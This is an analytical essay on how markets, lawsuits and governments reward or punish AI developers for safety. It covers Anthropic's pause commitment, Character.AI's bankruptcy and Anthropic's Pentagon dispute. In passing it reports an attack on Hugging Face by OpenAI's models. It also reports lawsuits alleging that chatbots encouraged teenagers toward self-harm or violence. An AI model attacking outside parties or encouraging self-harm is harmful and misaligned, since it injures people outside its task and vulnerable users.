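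Some customers think the premium won't last. Matt Rogers, who runs Mill, told Axios in *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". Sacra notes that the coding company Cursor, which had relied heavily on Claude, built one of its own models on a Chinese open-weight model. Nobody seems to have published a clean test of the premium, which would take two models that a buyer's staff rated equal on the buyer's own tasks and measure how much more the buyer would pay for the one from the more careful company.

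The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026 was a rough test of whether bad news drives away business customers. It did no obvious damage to OpenAI's business sales. A slightly larger share of businesses paid OpenAI in August than in May, according to Ramp, and spending on OpenAI's models overtook spending on Anthropic's at OpenRouter in early September.

OpenAI's new model, Astra, was winning customers at about the same time, so the attack may have lost OpenAI some sales that Astra more than replaced. OpenAI's visible response may also have reassured people. Developers release models so often that the effect of an incident on sales is usually hard to separate from the effect of a release. It would be more useful to compare leaks of customers' files with attacks on outsiders. If businesses leave a supplier after the leaks but not after the attacks, they are paying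 only for their own safety.

Customers also leave for reasons unrelated to safety or quality, such as losing trust in a supplier that starts competing with them. Sacra, citing Forbes, reports that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

The evidence is clearest on how customers respond to weakened commitments. Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause in February 2026. In Ramp's data, which still used the old method, the share of businesses paying the company rose from 19.5% in January to 34.4% in April. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May (Patience, 2026, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). If many businesses had been paying for the old promise, growth should have slowed at least a little, but it sped up.

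Two other events that month make this harder to interpret. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which gave businesses a new reason to buy. The company also publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, which may have helped its reputation more than the new policy hurt it. But the promise to pause was Anthropic's most important promise to the public, and weakening it did not visibly reduce sales. Most business customers had probably never read the promise, and a developer has little commercial reason to keep a commitment that its customers don't know about.

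## Consumers, courts and governments as selectors

Businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue, but consumers, courts and governments also affect which AI companies grow. Consumers choose which chatbots to install, and bereaved families can sue a company they blame for a death. A government can buy a company's product, refuse to buy it, or stop the company from selling it to anyone. The best recent evidence comes from Character.AI's bankruptcy and from Anthropic's disputes with the US government in 2026.

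### Character.AI's rise and bankruptcy

Character.AI runs an app on which people talk to AI characters, many of which imitate celebrities or fictional figures. Two former Google employees, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, founded the company in 2021. By March 2023 it had raised $150 million and was valued at $1 billion, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). At one point the app had 20 million monthly users who spent an average of 80 minutes a day on it, and The Decoder reported that most of them were Generation Z or younger.

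The founders went back to Google in August 2024. Later that year Megan Garcia, of Florida, sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families also sued, alleging that the chatbots had shown their children sexual content or encouraged self-harm or violence. In October 2025 the company said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Bloomberg's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the decision to pressure from lawmakers and the lawsuits. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's.

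On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the app with a bid worth over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that about $24.7 million of that was cash. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. The two bids add up to about 5% of the 2023 valuation. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

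### Lawsuits, lost users or a bad business?

Character.AI told the bankruptcy court that its high costs, together with "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it unable to support itself. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports figures from Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026, it averaged about $7 million a month on computing and $2.5 million on staff. Its revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month.

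On these figures, the lawsuits can explain only part of the company's losses. With computing and staff costing about $9.5 million a month, the company would have lost $4.2 million a month before legal costs, even at its record revenue. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. If August was a typical month, legal costs made up at most about half of the loss. They were probably much less, since the company had other expenses and may have earned less than its record. According to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, the bankruptcy filings also indicate that legal costs contributed but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

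Many AI companies lose money, though, and survive because investors keep paying. The lawsuits may have done more damage by frightening investors away than through legal bills. *Character.AI破产启示录* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report, says that none of 28 potential buyers wanted the whole company, and partly blames the risk of fines and damages. This evidence is second-hand, and the monthly losses could just as easily have put buyers off. The founders had also left before Garcia sued, so her lawsuit cannot explain their departure.

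It is harder to tell how many users left. iMagazine's *Character.AI ogłasza upadłość* (2026) puts the user base at about 12 million when the company filed for bankruptcy, down from The Decoder's figure of 20 million, but the figure in the Chinese report is still more than 20 million. The sale covers 21 million accounts, some of which may be inactive. If the lower figure is right, the company caused some of the decline by restricting minors. Users also complained about advertising, limits on use and worse conversations.

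Losing users may not have hurt much, because few of them paid. According to the Chinese report, there were about 139,000 subscribers, less than 0.7% of users, and every conversation with the others used computing power. The deaths also didn't turn consumers against AI companions in general. Such apps took in $150 million through phones in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as three years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026).

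Character.AI looks mostly like an ordinary business failure that lawsuits made worse. Its revenue had never covered its computing costs, and it lacked the outside money that keeps larger AI companies going.

The lawsuits had a clearer effect on the company's conduct. About a year after Garcia sued, the company adapted in the direction of caution by closing its main feature to minors. The lawsuits could have this effect because the alleged victims were identifiable and their families could point to particular conversations.

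A company's ability to survive a lawsuit depends heavily on how much money it has. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, but the company has continued to grow. Courts may therefore remove poor companies more readily than careless ones. Bankruptcy also limits what victims can collect. Character.AI reported assets of $50 million to $100 million, and anyone with an unsettled claim will have to compete with its other creditors.

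The app will probably outlast the company. PYMNTS reports that forty state attorneys general asked the court to attach privacy and safety conditions to any sale, and the company says it will not transfer the accounts of users under 18. If the new owner follows those terms, officials will have made the product somewhat safer without taking it off the market.

### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

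In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The two sides later disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted access for every lawful purpose, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

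The talks failed in February 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, said he was declaring the company a supply-chain risk. That label bars a supplier's products from military systems and from contractors' work on them. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, Axios reports.

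OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Critics replied that OpenAI's agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. Goldman notes that OpenAI had already removed explicit bans on military and warfare uses from its policies in 2024. This put it in a good position to replace Anthropic.

Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government refused any restrictions on national security grounds. One can reasonably defend this position, since elected officials and the law are supposed to decide what the military does, and a commander can't easily plan around a supplier who may object to a mission. The government also argued that Anthropic might tamper with software the military depended on.

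Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for disagreeing, and that the same could happen to any contractor whose views officials disliked. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court that the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports his argument that officials had instead used a label normally reserved for companies from hostile countries.

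A cautious company loses one sale when a buyer goes elsewhere, but it can lose much more if the buyer also tells others not to deal with it. Only a government can order that by law.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to fight in two courts. According to Anthropic's brief to the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a case in San Francisco concerned one law, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a designation under the other (Anthropic, 2026). The second law, which dates from 2018, is rarely used, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. The blog also says the Pentagon chose this law over ending the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

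| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Blocked the first designation while the case continued |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to pause the second designation |
| August | Federal district court, San Francisco | Ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic's speech |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the second designation by two votes to one |

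The judge in San Francisco thought the government's behaviour was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Officials had considered using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. They also kept negotiating after announcing the ban, and later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

The majority in Washington concluded that the Pentagon had enough reason to see a risk in keeping Claude in its systems. Both rulings can stand because the courts applied different laws, and the Washington ruling alone allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

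The decision could also influence companies that had no part in the dispute. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. An AI developer that hopes to sell to the Pentagon now has a reason to leave limits on use out of its contracts. If developers do this, the government will have made the industry less restrictive without putting any company out of business.

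Anthropic gained some goodwill among people it might want to hire. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) records that employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacity. Retired senior military officers filed another.

### What the refusal did to sales and downloads

Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation was likely to affect its revenue and investors, according to *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* (So, 2026). But in April the court described this as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", the government technology news site MeriTalk reports.

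The sales figures so far fit the court's description. Nobody has published an estimate of the revenue Anthropic lost, but the contract's full value of $200 million was only slightly more than the company took in each day in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's sales also kept growing rapidly after the dispute.

The loss could have been greater if the ban had covered all of military contractors' work. But government lawyers told the San Francisco court that the first designation did not stop contractors from using Claude in their other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A contractor could therefore drop Claude from a missile project and keep using it in the rest of its business.

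Rapid growth can also hide lost sales. Some agencies and contractors presumably bought from OpenAI or Google instead, and Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute. Anthropic had enough other customers to withstand it, but the same refusal might have bankrupted a developer that got half its revenue from military contracts.

Consumers seem to have liked the refusal. In the days after Anthropic stood up to the Pentagon, Claude rose to the top of the download chart in Apple's App Store, according to Axios. The ranking reflects what people did, but it doesn't show how many downloaded the app or whether they went on to use it or pay for it. The dispute also gave Claude a lot of publicity, so some people may have installed it out of curiosity.

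Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by 36% in about two weeks around the time of the dispute. Goldman attributes the rise to strong demand for Anthropic's coding models. The refusal is unlikely to have caused it, because consumers supply too little of the company's revenue to explain such a jump, and businesses do not usually choose a supplier that quickly in response to a news story.

The download chart is weak evidence against the claim that the public never rewards restraint. But OpenAI was so far ahead in the consumer market that Anthropic would have needed many weeks of similar downloads to catch up.

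### When the government controls who may sell

If a government refuses to buy a model, the developer still has its other customers, but if the government blocks the model's release, the developer can lose them too. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. These probably included Fable 5, which had gone on general sale earlier in June. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

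The withdrawal lasted 19 days. If it cut Anthropic's sales by 10% during that time, the company lost about $240 million, more than the whole value of its Pentagon contract. The true figure could be much higher or lower, since some customers would have used Anthropic's older models while they waited and others may have tried a rival's.

OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. It initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it imposes no licensing requirement, but an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

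Such a system could help cautious developers, since a 30-day wait for everyone would give them time to test without falling behind their rivals.

Government approval can reward caution only if developers know which precautions get a model approved. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information. A developer that cannot see the rules may reasonably conclude that good relations with officials matter as much as good tests. Anthropic was in court against one part of the government while another decided whether the company could sell its best models. That would worry any company thinking of refusing a government request, though it doesn't prove that the Commerce Department acted out of hostility.

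Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide. Customers might delay purchases, decide against them or ask for extra protection in their contracts. A hospital that agrees with Anthropic about autonomous weapons might still hesitate to build its records system on a model that the government could withdraw.

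This backlash would hurt Anthropic because of its safety positions, but the backlash's size is unknown, and the company's sales were still growing quickly when it gave the warning.

### Limits on use and precautions against accidents

The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on use, but there is no sign that it objected to the company's tests, security measures or research on making models behave as intended. An army has good reason to want all of these, because a model that malfunctions or leaks secrets endangers its own soldiers. Military buyers might pay extra for them. The dispute is therefore good evidence that a developer can lose a customer by restricting what the customer may do, but little evidence of what happens to a developer that takes more care to prevent accidents.

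Some precautions both prevent accidents and set a moral or political limit. A ban on fully autonomous weapons prevents accidents when a model makes too many mistakes to choose targets safely, but it becomes purely a moral or political limit if the model gets reliable enough. A military buyer might accept the ban only while the model is unreliable.

Consumers also seem to treat refusals of harmful uses differently from precautions against accidents. Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause dangerous development, a precaution against catastrophic accidents, within about a week of refusing the Pentagon's terms. Claude still went to the top of the download chart. People could understand a refusal to help with mass surveillance from a headline. The weaker promise was harder to notice, and people who did notice it may have cared more about the refusal.

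A company can limit the use of its product without losing official support. Lawmakers had pressed for Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors, for example. The official response depends on who loses from the limit. Few people in power will defend a teenager's access to a companion app, whereas the Pentagon can defend its own access to Claude and punish a supplier that restricts it.

Lawsuits and consumer pressure give developers little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because families can sue only after someone has been hurt and consumers react mainly to conduct that makes the news. A government that reviews models before release could act earlier and on behalf of people who are not customers, but it would have to tell developers what it expects of them.
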